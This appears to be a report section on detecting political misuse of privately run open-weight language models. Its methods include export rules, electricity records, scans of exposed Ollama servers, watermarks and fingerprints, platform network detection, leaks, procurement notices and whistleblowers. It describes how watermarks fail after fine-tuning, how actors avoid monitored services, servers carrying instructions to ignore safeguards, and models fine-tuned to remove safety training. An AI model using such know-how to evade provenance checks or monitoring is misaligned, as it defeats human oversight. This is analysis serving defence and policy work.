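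WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. The agency had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and it had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed that law. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule.

WilmerHale also calls the threshold notably low because it will cover many commercial data centres, but some political misuse would fall below it. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays a TechCrunch calculation that the threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. On the assumptions above, reading the messages of 50 million people with Ergo takes 74 servers, or 592 chips. A company in an embargoed country could rent that many without triggering the rule. Running ten thousand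 agents would take 1,200 chips, which exceeds the threshold.

The rule does not cover most countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries, which include Belarus, China, Iran and Nicaragua but not South Korea, Germany or Brazil, where the coup plots described earlier took place. A plotter in one of those three countries who rented a foreign server would face only the cloud company's own checks, and could use a front company to pass them.

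### Electricity and satellite images

Electricity companies meter their customers' use, and grid operators hold applications for large new connections. Police have long used such records to find indoor cannabis farms, whose strong lamps use a lot of electricity.

In May 2021, West Midlands Police raided a unit on an industrial estate in Sandwell, England, because of its wiring, its visitors and the heat a drone had detected. They expected cannabis plants but found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity. The heat correctly indicated heavy power use but not its purpose. Officers looking for an illegal AI system could similarly mistake a Bitcoin mine for one, since both produce steady heat all day.

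Governments are starting to collect better data on larger sites. Since 2024, the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. About 49 of the eight-chip servers would reach that level, enough to read the messages of roughly 33 million people with Ergo. The requirement exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, which could include some of the government facilities an outsider would most want to know about. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres in the country would have to disclose their power use and AI chip imports, The Vanguard USA reported.

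Below such thresholds, an investigator would normally need the utility's records, which the law may protect. In 2018, an American appeals court ruled that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it collected household electricity readings every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people did at home. The court allowed the programme but suggested that it might decide otherwise if police had easy access to the data. Investigators would also have to distinguish a hidden server from the many innocent causes of a high bill, such as an electric car or a swimming pool.

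Epoch AI estimates the power of the largest AI data centres from permits, company announcements and commercial satellite images, which don't require the owner's cooperation. Analysts can watch a site's construction and count the cooling units on its roof, which help indicate how much power it draws because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat that the building has to remove.

Overhead imagery works well for finding the giant sites where companies train new models, but poorly for finding where people run finished ones. At four servers to a rack, the 150 servers needed to run 10,000 agents would fill 38 racks, which fit in one large room. If that room is inside an existing government data centre, a photograph of the roof may show no change. A new two-megawatt building might be visible, but it would look like thousands of other commercial sites.

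The usefulness of power records also depends on who controls them. A president planning a self-coup could put servers in a military base with its own generators, where the president's own government would own the building and supply the electricity.

### Model servers left open to the internet

Some local deployments are visible to anyone on the internet because their owners connected them without protection. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for deployments running Ollama, the program that the Peer Review tool and CopyCop's script both used.

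The researchers scanned for 293 days and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. China had a little over 30 percent of the hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026). The total covers every host seen during the whole period, not the number running at any one time. The researchers saw 36 percent of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. They may also have counted the same machine twice if its home connection changed internet address between scans.

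Besides capacity, a scan of this kind can reveal which models an exposed server offers, whether they can use tools, and the system prompt, which contains the owner's standing instructions to the model. Almost half the hosts advertised models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, had standard "uncensored" instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS says the true number is probably higher because it could see only some of the prompts.

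A security service that exposed its server could therefore reveal what it uses the server for, which its electricity bill would not show. If the scan retrieved an instruction to list everyone who mentions a strike, that would be strong evidence of political misuse. Instructions to ignore safeguards are weak evidence of it, since novelists and hobbyists use them too.

Finding the owner is often harder than finding the server. More than half the hosts were on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet connections, and the researchers could not classify the network type of 19 percent. Strangers can also use an exposed server without the owner's knowledge. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could use these servers to produce spam or disinformation while the owner pays for the electricity. An investigator who traced a propaganda campaign to such a server might find an owner who had only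 failed to secure it.

A careful private deployment would not appear in the study. Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine unless the user changes a setting. An organisation can change that setting to share a model among its staff and still block outsiders with a firewall or a private network. It could also use software that the search did not cover, or disconnect the server from the internet. The 175,108 hosts are those that their owners left reachable, so the count can't show how many private deployments exist or what people do with them.

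## What can published content, insiders and leaked documents reveal?

People who run a model privately still leave evidence elsewhere. A propaganda unit has to publish its posts, and a ministry has to buy equipment and employ staff. Anyone can study public text, but it rarely identifies who produced it. Internal documents can show who gave the orders and why, but somebody has to risk releasing them.

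### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a slight bias in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but software can detect. In a widely used scheme published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, software selects part of the vocabulary, called the green list, before the model chooses each token. The selection depends on a secret key and the preceding text. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The list keeps changing, so no single word becomes conspicuously common.

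Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If each list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, an unmarked 200-token text should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. A text with 90 green tokens is 6.5 standard deviations above that. Fewer than one in a hundred million unmarked texts would score that high.

The test is much weaker on a short post. At the same proportion, a 20-token post would have nine green tokens instead of the expected five, and about one in 24 unmarked posts would have at least nine by chance. An investigator can get a reliable result by combining many posts, but must first work out which ones belong together.

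A company that hosts its model can watermark the text by biasing the choice of tokens on its own servers. With open weights, the user's software chooses the tokens and can leave this bias out, so researchers have tried to build watermarks into the weights themselves. Even a perfect watermark of this kind would identify the model but not the user, because every copy of the released file carries the same one. A test for the watermark would give the same result for a troll's comment and a student's essay.

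### How a fingerprint differs

A developer has to add a watermark before releasing a model. A fingerprint relies on features the model already has, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains, so it also works on models that are already public. It serves a different purpose, helping to show whether one model derives from another.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions to test whether one model is derived from another. The original model consistently gets these questions wrong in a way that unrelated models seldom do, because a shared unusual mistake is better evidence of a family connection than a shared correct answer. In one comparison, the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions. A Qwen model from a later generation did so on 10, the number expected from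 random guessing among four options.

The investigator has to be able to query the suspect model, which is possible with a public chatbot, a contractor's product, a machine police have seized or a server its owner left open to the internet. Nobody outside a ministry can query a model on the ministry's private network.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, try to identify the model behind a text without access to that model. In one of their examples, a developer suspects that a social media bot uses its model but has only the bot's posts. Their method relies on language models remembering text from late in their training better than earlier text. If the bot's posts fit the order in which the developer's model saw its training data, the bot probably uses that model or a derivative. Because developers normally shuffle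 the data at random, an unrelated author's text should show no such pattern, and the test can give the exact risk of a false match.

One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens; 300,000 tokens would be 7,500 posts at 40 tokens each. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, or perhaps ten posts, but the developer must first retrain copies of the model through the last part of its training. Both versions require the order of the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private. If a Chinese police unit used Qwen to harass dissidents, the test would require Alibaba's help, which the company has little reason to give.

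### How well each survives later training

Many people who use open-weight models modify them, so a watermark is of little use if ordinary modifications erase it. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested five watermarks on a Llama model with seven billion weights. Compressing the model to four bits per weight barely affected detection, but after a short round of further training on general web text, the detectors identified only 9 to 48 percent of the model's texts. They concluded that no existing watermark was durable enough.

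In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) report better results with a watermark in the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a score for each token. They then trained the marked model to follow instructions, a change many users make. Their detector still caught every news-style text but only about 70 percent of answers to instructions, which are what most people want from a model.

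| Method | Later change to the model | Detected before | Detected after | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five watermarks (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Further training on web text | 81 to 99 percent of texts | 9 to 48 percent | 5 percent |
| OpenStamp watermark, news-style text | Instruction training | Almost 100 percent | 100 percent | 1 percent |
| OpenStamp watermark, answers to instructions | Instruction training | Not reported | 70 percent | 1 percent |
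| Stemma fingerprint | Fine-tuning, merging, compression and other changes | Not applicable | 88 percent of related pairs | 1 percent |

Merging, which combines the weights of several models, also weakened the earlier watermarks. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a watermark that survived every merging method tested.

The fingerprint result comes from 770 pairs of public models, of which 98 were related. At Zhang and colleagues' threshold, the method would find about 86 of the 98 related pairs and wrongly link about seven of the 672 unrelated ones. Four older methods found between 7 and 19 percent of the related pairs. The worst of them had done much better in the paper that introduced it, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which tested about 700 suspect models and reported that it beat three rivals. One reason for the difference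 is that Zhang and colleagues often questioned the original and suspect models in different formats. When they used the same format for both, the best older method found 82 percent of the related pairs and their own method found 90 percent.

Fingerprints therefore seem to survive ordinary changes better than watermarks, although the two kinds of test measure different things. Neither result is strong evidence about owners who want to avoid recognition, since Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identified most of 76 derivative models from how they refuse requests, but reports that the method is vulnerable when someone has deliberately broken a model's safety training. CopyCop's operators probably used models altered in this way.

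Adoption is also a problem. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found that none mentioned provenance measures, though some developers may use them without saying so. OpenStamp also can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public, because its security depends on keeping those weights secret. Tse and colleagues' framework lists the absence of enforceable labels on AI-generated content as a separate risk of open release.

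### How platforms find coordinated accounts

Social media companies can look for networks of fake accounts by comparing how accounts behave, without knowing which model wrote the posts or whether a model wrote them at all. Accounts in a network may log in from the same device or internet address, have been created on the same afternoon, share the same links seconds apart and mostly like each other's posts.

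Suppose two unrelated accounts each post 20 times a day at random moments. The second has about a 2.8 percent chance of posting within a minute of any given post by the first, so this would happen five or six times over 200 posts. If it happened 150 times, one person or program would probably be running both accounts. Real users don't post at random, because thousands of them react to the same goal or speech. Investigators therefore have to compare the pair with other accounts that follow the same subjects.

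AI makes copied-and-pasted messages a less useful clue to a network than they used to be, because a model can reword a message for each account. Rewording doesn't change the login records or the timing, though. Meta said in 2024 that generative AI had given the operations it removed only incremental gains and had not stopped Meta from disrupting them. That assessment predates software agents that can run an account for weeks, so it may be too optimistic now.

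Meta's rules ban "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning networks of fake accounts that work together to manipulate public debate, whatever opinion they express. The rule suits this problem well, but enforcing it depends on staff. The staff numbers that platforms publish mostly cover moderators who review posts, not the much smaller teams that trace networks. Australia's online safety regulator found in January 2024 that X had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30 percent after Elon Musk bought the company. In February 2025, the US Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed leads to platforms.

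Outsiders have lost some of their access too. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track how posts spread. European Union rules, however, have let approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms since October 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Platforms can act quickly when they investigate, as they reportedly did against the Takaichi campaign. But a platform can see only what happens on its own service, so it has no accounts to remove when a ministry uses AI to sort letters.

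### What downloads and public variants show

Hugging Face publishes download counts for each model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 prominent open language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million.

These figures count repeated automatic downloads, and they also understate large private deployments. Lambert and Brand point out that an organisation that downloads a model once and runs it on its own machines counts as one download, however large the deployment. A ministry with 100,000 staff would add one to the total, while a programmer whose test system fetched the same model every hour would add 8,760 in a year.

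Hugging Face's internal records are more precise. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used them to count each user at most once a day. This method would reduce the programmer's total to 365 and leave the ministry's at one.

They also found that many people no longer download a model from its developer. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on personal computers. It had 16.4 percent of downloads, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek's own account. A developer that tracked only downloads from its own account would miss many of the people using its model.

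Public variants can reveal more than download counts because their makers often describe what they are for. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers can test these to learn what a determined user could do with them. But someone who fine-tuned a model to recognise dissidents' slang would have no need to publish it, and few people would notice if they did. Longpre and colleagues left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed about a million of the site's 1.88 million models but only 2.4 percent of all downloads. That cutoff makes sense for a study of the market, but it would exclude a tool built for one police force.

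### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University reported on 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system called GoPro that collects social media data, profiles individuals and generates messages tailored to them. GoLaxy had compiled information on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures and commentators. The company disputed the researchers' account.

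According to press reports, the system used DeepSeek. Those reports don't establish whether GoLaxy ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers or paid for a hosted version. If it ran them itself, no AI developer would have had records of the profiles or the messages, and the leak may be the only evidence outsiders will ever see.

The documents reveal more about what GoLaxy planned and offered to clients than about what it achieved. Companies that sell propaganda systems have the same reason to exaggerate as the people who wrote the Qianyue sales pitches. A list of 117 members of Congress is harder to dismiss because somebody had to compile it, but much of the information in it could have come from public sources.

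The leak came too late for some of the people it concerned. The documents linked GoLaxy to work in Hong Kong around the national security law of 2020, five years before publication, and to Taiwan's election of January 2024, nineteen months before publication. The data on the Americans on the list may not have been used yet, since the researchers described its collection but no campaign that had used it. Vanderbilt did not name its source, so it is hard to say whether the documents could have come out sooner.

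### The Geedge Networks leak

A month later, a group of news organisations and human rights groups reported on more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells systems for monitoring and blocking internet traffic. Fang Binxing, widely known as the father of China's national firewall, helped found the company. The documents identified Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers and described work in Chinese provinces, including Xinjiang.

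Language models play little part in the published findings. Geedge's equipment sits inside the networks of internet providers and examines the data passing through. It uses machine learning to recognise encrypted traffic, such as connections to a VPN, so that a government can block it. Even if all models had been closed, a chatbot company's records would not have revealed any of this.

The leak was unusually detailed, with more than 500 gigabytes of material that included source code, work logs and messages between colleagues. Reporters could compare the documents with each other and with technical measurements in the countries concerned, so the leak provided much better evidence than a sales brochure would.

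But the customers had been using the equipment for years. Amnesty International found that Geedge had been supplying Pakistan's new firewall since 2023, two years before the leak became public. Amnesty said its Pakistan investigation took a year, so some of the delay came from checking the material. The firewall was still running, so Pakistani users could still benefit from learning what it did.

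### Procurement notices that name DeepSeek

Public tenders can appear before a system exists, as the Zhangjiang notice did. In October 2025, Reuters reported on a review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records about military AI. The review found a dozen tenders from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army named DeepSeek, and one that named Qwen.

These tenders show that Chinese military buyers wanted DeepSeek, but there are too few to measure how widely they use it. Reuters did not draw a random sample, and secret purchases don't appear in public notices. A unit that downloads a model onto a server it already owns may never issue a tender. The difference between twelve and one could also reflect how fashionable DeepSeek was in early 2025.

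In a larger study, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. The notices show how many suppliers the army deals with, but most are too early to show the effect of DeepSeek's best-known model, released in January 2025.

Procurement notices are most useful when they describe the task and where the model has to run. A notice for "a large language model for office use" gives little detail about either. An order for a server with DeepSeek installed, connected to a database of residents and able to flag petitioners, would be evidence of local deployment and likely repression. It would not show whether the supplier delivered a working system or whom the officers later watched.

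This evidence exists because governments publish tenders to attract bids and limit corruption. Chinese authorities can stop publishing tenders that embarrass them, and foreign researchers can copy a tender only while it is online.

### Whom do whistleblower laws protect?

New AI whistleblower laws mostly protect people who work for AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

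The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, through certain incidents such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. An engineer who discovered that an executive was building a secret loyalty into a model might struggle to show that a planned coup meets that definition. California's older law on employees who report illegal conduct could help them more.

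The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of dangers to national security as well as public safety.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects a wider group: employees, former employees, contractors and people who work for suppliers. The European Commission has run a channel for confidential reports since November 2025. The directive could therefore protect a technician who installed an illegal AI system for a city's police. But it leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

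These exceptions matter because people inside the state are the most likely to notice local political misuse. In the United States, most civilian federal employees have some protection if they report illegal conduct, but the main law excludes the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. Staff at those agencies must use separate procedures, and nobody may lawfully give classified documents to a journalist. An employee of a Chinese police bureau who did something similar could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

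A developer's staff have the strongest whistleblower protection, but they know nothing about a particular private deployment once the weights are public. An administrator who runs a ministry's server can see the instructions given to the model and the results, but often has the least protection.

### Does automation leave fewer people to talk?

If AI replaces officials, fewer people will know enough to expose a plot. Suppose each person with direct knowledge has a one percent chance of speaking out in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that at least one speaks out that year is about 95 percent. With 30, it falls to about 26 percent.

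The calculation unrealistically treats everyone's knowledge as equal. One of 300 online commentators may know only the day's instructions, while one of 30 engineers may have access to the whole system and be able to copy it in an evening. The Geedge leak contained far more than a censor could have described from memory. Automation may therefore lead to fewer but more revealing leaks.

It also can't remove everyone, because somebody has to approve the money, install the servers, connect the databases, write the model's instructions and repair whatever breaks. If the purpose is to arrest people, officers still have to make the arrests, though they may not know how a name got onto their list. The leaders can choose this smaller group for its loyalty and pay it well. Members might also be discouraged from speaking because they would know that investigators had only 30 people to suspect.

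Suppliers are harder to control. GoLaxy and Geedge both sold technology to governments, and no single ministry controlled their staff, partners and foreign customers. Their leaks show that states still relied on outside firms for complicated systems in 2025, though two cases can't show how often suppliers leak.

Open weights weaken this safeguard for simpler work, because a security service can download a model without a contract with its developer. For a large system, the service would probably still hire a contractor. For propaganda made with a model that runs on a single gaming graphics card, two trusted people might be enough. The Reichsbürger plotters in Germany, however, had to keep approaching soldiers and police officers. AI would not have removed that need, because their plan required people to storm a parliament.

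### Comparing the signals

| Signal | When it becomes available | What it can show | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark or fingerprint | After publication, or once someone can question the model | Which model or model family | The developer's cooperation, in many cases |
| Platform investigation | Days to months after posting begins | Linked accounts and sometimes their location | A platform with the staff and the will to look |
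| Downloads and public variants | Often before any misuse | Which models are popular and what people have changed | A registry that publishes its data |
| Procurement notice | Often months before the system works | Buyer, supplier and planned functions | A government that publishes tenders |
| Leaked documents | Often years after the work begins | Plans, customers, code and internal discussions | A source willing to take the risk, and a free press somewhere |
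| Whistleblower | At any stage | Orders, purpose and the people responsible | Courts that protect the source, or a safe way to stay anonymous |

The two earliest signals, downloads and procurement notices, show only what an organisation could do. Evidence of what it intends comes mostly from people and their documents. A whistleblower can provide this evidence in time to prevent harm, but GoLaxy's work in Hong Kong and Geedge's in Pakistan had each been under way for years before becoming public.

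The press and courts in other countries can respond to misuse. A Canadian newspaper, an Austrian one and several foreign human rights groups helped publish the Geedge findings, which no newspaper in Myanmar could safely have done. Foreign publication can warn exiles, embarrass a supplier and support sanctions, but it can't give a detained activist a fair trial and does little to protect a source who still lives under the government they exposed.

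## How much does the lost visibility matter, and can it be restored?

An AI company's records can sometimes reveal plans much sooner than a leak does. But open release removes that chance only if the people making the plans would otherwise have used a service whose operator could see their activity. Some governments can get closed models without monitoring or train their own, and some plotters would manage without AI.

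### What open release adds

The marginal risk of a model is the danger its release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, other open ones or older tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposes a six-step test for it. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes how serious the threat already is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

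In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The study on disinformation left out existing defences and gave no evidence of marginal risk. These gaps show that nobody had measured the risk properly, not that it is small. Their own analysis found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a considerable one for fake sexual images of real people. The first finding is now outdated. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, but GLM-5.3 can now produce working attacks on a web browser.

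The test measures harm, so it needs a small change to measure lost warnings. Open release prevents a warning only if the actor would otherwise have used a monitored service, the provider would have understood what it saw, and the warning would have reached someone able to act. If each of these three conditions had an even chance of being met, open release would prevent one warning for every eight plots. These chances are invented, and the real ones differ greatly between actors.

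| Actor | Could it get a closed model without outside monitoring? | Could it train its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling government | Yes, from a willing supplier or a domestic developer it controls | Yes, with enough money and staff |
| Faction inside a government | Perhaps, on the state's own systems, where other officials may hold the logs | Hardly, without colleagues noticing |
| Foreign influence contractor | Rarely, unless a state sponsor supplies one | Probably not |
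| Small outside group | No, though a reseller could hide its identity | No |

**A ruling government** can often pay to keep its AI use private without open weights. Some already run closed models on isolated networks. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing at early 2024 prices, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. Llama 2 is far weaker than current models, but a ministry that wants to sort letters doesn't need a current one. Open weights save such a government time and money, and they matter most to a state that has no AI industry and whose foreign suppliers might refuse to serve it.

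A supplier can be a check on how its AI is used even if it never sees a prompt. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees could object without usage records because they knew who the customer was. When a government downloads a model, the developer's staff don't learn who the user is.

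**A faction inside a government** has to hide from colleagues. If South Korea's counterintelligence command had used a closed model on a government network, loyal officials or a later inquiry might have found the logs. Ordering a separate system would have required signatures and a budget. Running a downloaded model on one office computer avoids the network logs, the signatures and the budget. The public mainly loses the chance that other officials would notice, since a developer wouldn't have seen requests on an isolated government network even if the model were closed.

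Foreign influence contractors are the clearest case of developers losing visibility. OpenAI found Dark Clark's internal reports because the operators used ChatGPT, while CopyCop apparently ran its own models and left no comparable records for a developer to find. Without open weights, a contractor like CopyCop's would probably have had to use a hosted service, under false names if necessary. Researchers could have studied its published articles either way.

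A small outside group has the fewest alternatives, so open weights change its options most, though they may have the least effect on the outcome. Germany's Reichsbürger plotters, for example, needed soldiers and weapons more than text, and the police found them without a warning from an AI provider.

#### Which comparison is the right one?

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that experts broadly agreed on judging openness by marginal risk. They agreed less on the baseline. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline and that people often struggle to settle on one. Suppose a developer releases another model that can polish a police report. The release hides almost no additional users from developers, because Qwen and Llama can already do this on a private machine. But the accumulated loss of visibility is much larger if the baseline is a world in which nobody had ever published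 weights.

The first comparison is the right one for a developer deciding about its next model, but if every developer uses it, nobody measures the combined effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase. As a hypothetical example, if each of ten releases led 5 percent of the power-seeking users still on hosted services to switch to private machines, about 40 percent would have switched after the tenth release.

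Marginal risk also leaves out the benefits of release, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 because the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping.

### How much would a provider add to the other signals?

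Losing a provider's records matters less if other evidence is likely to expose the same plot. A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much less. Suppose investigators have four other signals, such as a platform's inquiry, a procurement notice, a whistleblower and a leak from a supplier. Each signal has a 20 percent chance of exposing a given plot in time, independently of the others.

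The chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 percent. If a model provider also has an independent 50 percent chance of exposing the plot, the chance that it goes undetected halves to about 20 percent, and the chance of detection rises to about 80 percent.

Fifty percent is a generous assumption. At the one-in-eight chance from above, the provider would raise detection only from 59 to 64 percent. It would also add false alarms, which the calculation does not include.

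The result changes a great deal when one actor can suppress several signals at once. For example, a president might control procurement, intimidate officials and threaten suppliers, so that the only signal left comes from a foreign platform's investigators.

| What the actor can suppress | Detection without a provider | Detection with a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 percent | 80 percent |
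| Three of the four signals | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| All four signals | 0 percent | 50 percent |
| Three signals and the provider | 20 percent | 20 percent |

The provider adds about 20 percentage points if the actor can suppress nothing, and 40 if the actor suppresses three signals but can't reach the provider. A foreign provider is therefore most valuable against a government that controls everything else. But that government is also best able to avoid the provider by using a domestic company, an isolated network or a downloaded model. The last row then applies, and it would often apply even if nobody published weights.

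Signals can fail together without anyone having that much power, because careful people tend to be careful about everything. Suppose half of all plotters leave no trace in any of the four signals, while each signal has an independent 40 percent chance of exposing any given plotter in the careless half. Each signal then exposes 20 percent of all plotters, but the four together expose only 44 percent, compared with 59 percent if their failures were unrelated.

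The provider may add little in this situation. If it caught every careless plotter and no careful one, its success rate would still be 50 percent, but overall detection would rise only from 44 to 50 percent. OpenAI's published cases suggest something like this happens, since they include people who pasted internal police reports into a foreign chatbot. Nobody knows how strong the overlap is, so the 80 percent figure is best treated as an upper limit under these assumptions.

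### The case against relying on developers' records

Records that could expose a plotter could also expose the plotter's opponents. In 2004, the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website a summary of official instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. A chatbot's records could hold much more than account details, including a dissident's drafts, fears and contacts.

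Even if a company resists official requests for user data, its employees can leak that data to a government. In 2019, American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing information about critics of the Saudi government to Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted one of them in 2022, while the other had left the country. Running a model locally is a sensible precaution for a dissident who faces this risk, because the developer never receives the data and so has nothing to hand over. But this also prevents the developer from seeing when someone uses the model to plan a plot.

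Monitoring also gives AI companies political intelligence about people who have done nothing wrong. If the staff of three rival parties all use one hosted model, its provider could learn each party's next announcement and its staff's private doubts about their own candidate. Summaries without names could still be valuable. A government that learned that questions about organising a strike had tripled in one province could use that to decide where to send the police.

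The most serious objection is that monitoring could help someone seize power. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's lawmakers had to get past soldiers and police to vote down martial law. Suppose a system built to detect plots against the constitution had let the counterintelligence command demand live records from every AI provider. The command could have looked for people drafting the motion to repeal martial law or asking about ways into the National Assembly, and sent soldiers to find them.

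The danger could also come from the company. Davidson and colleagues worry about executives who use their own AI systems without oversight. If nobody could run a capable model privately, such an executive might be able to read opponents' plans while keeping the company's internal use out of the logs. Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally that developers of closed models alone decide what counts as acceptable use, and that open weights spread this decision among more people.

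#### Can privacy-preserving analysis answer this?

Supporters of monitoring can reply that providers could use a system such as Anthropic's Clio instead of reading everyone's conversations. This protects ordinary users from curious employees and reduces what a corrupt insider could copy.

Privacy-preserving analysis suits large networks of fake accounts much better than small conspiracies such as coups. Suppose a system reports a topic only when at least 1,000 accounts discuss it, to prevent analysts from identifying individuals. It would report a protest movement with 50,000 members but never a plot with 20. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal the plot, along with every small support group, union branch and prayer circle. Privacy-preserving analysis also can't stop a government from demanding the original conversations if the provider still keeps them.

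#### Can oversight and narrow rules answer it?

Another reply is to let someone other than the government and the company control access. A provider could require a court's approval before searching for political offences, and record every search in a log its own staff cannot alter. Informing legislators from all major parties, as Davidson and colleagues propose, would make it harder for one faction to use the results secretly.

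These safeguards are most useful where courts and legislatures are independent. A ruler who has already packed the courts could easily get the approval. A provider based abroad might refuse, but a government can threaten its local staff or block its service. Deleting conversations promptly protects people more reliably in such a country, although it also destroys evidence that a later court might need.

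Narrow reporting rules would limit the damage from mistakes. A company might report only a specific plan to use force against an elected institution or to falsify a vote, and never send lists of people who asked suspicious questions. Under such a rule, the bodyguard's three questions about martial law would stay private. A draft decree banning all meetings of lawmakers might qualify if other messages showed that someone meant to issue it. However, the company would not report early and ambiguous signs, which give the most time to respond.

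Together, these replies make a reasonable case for limited monitoring of hosted services in countries with independent institutions. They don't justify making everyone use a hosted service. That would take privacy away from clinics, journalists and dissidents, while governments with isolated networks could keep running models unobserved.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can stop before publishing the weights. For example, Z.ai intended from the start to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, but on 14 August 2026 it said it would hold them back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It published them eleven days later, on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

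During those eleven days, Z.ai could control who used the model and study what they did with it, but it intended this arrangement to be temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use those companies' strongest hacking models.

The eleven-day delay before the weights are released makes more sense for hacking than for political misuse. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, and maintainers can repair some flaws before attackers get the weights. The delay gives no similar protection to a dissident whose posts a ministry wants to analyse, because a ministry that prefers to work privately can wait for the weights.

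Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, people had been using it on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha. A longer stage of hosted access would give a developer more information. If it offered a model through its own API for six months, it could learn which kinds of misuse were common and train the model to resist them. It would still be unable to see what users did once they moved to private copies, and they could train the resistance out.

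Z.ai keeps a small part of its control through the licence for GLM-5.3, which resembles the permissive MIT licence except for one clause. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* explains that some companies selling access to hosted models must undergo a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds $10 billion. Z.ai may therefore learn which very large companies host GLM-5.3 and what safeguards they use. The clause doesn't let Z.ai see their customers' prompts, and it doesn't cover someone running the model for their own use.

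### Access for vetted users

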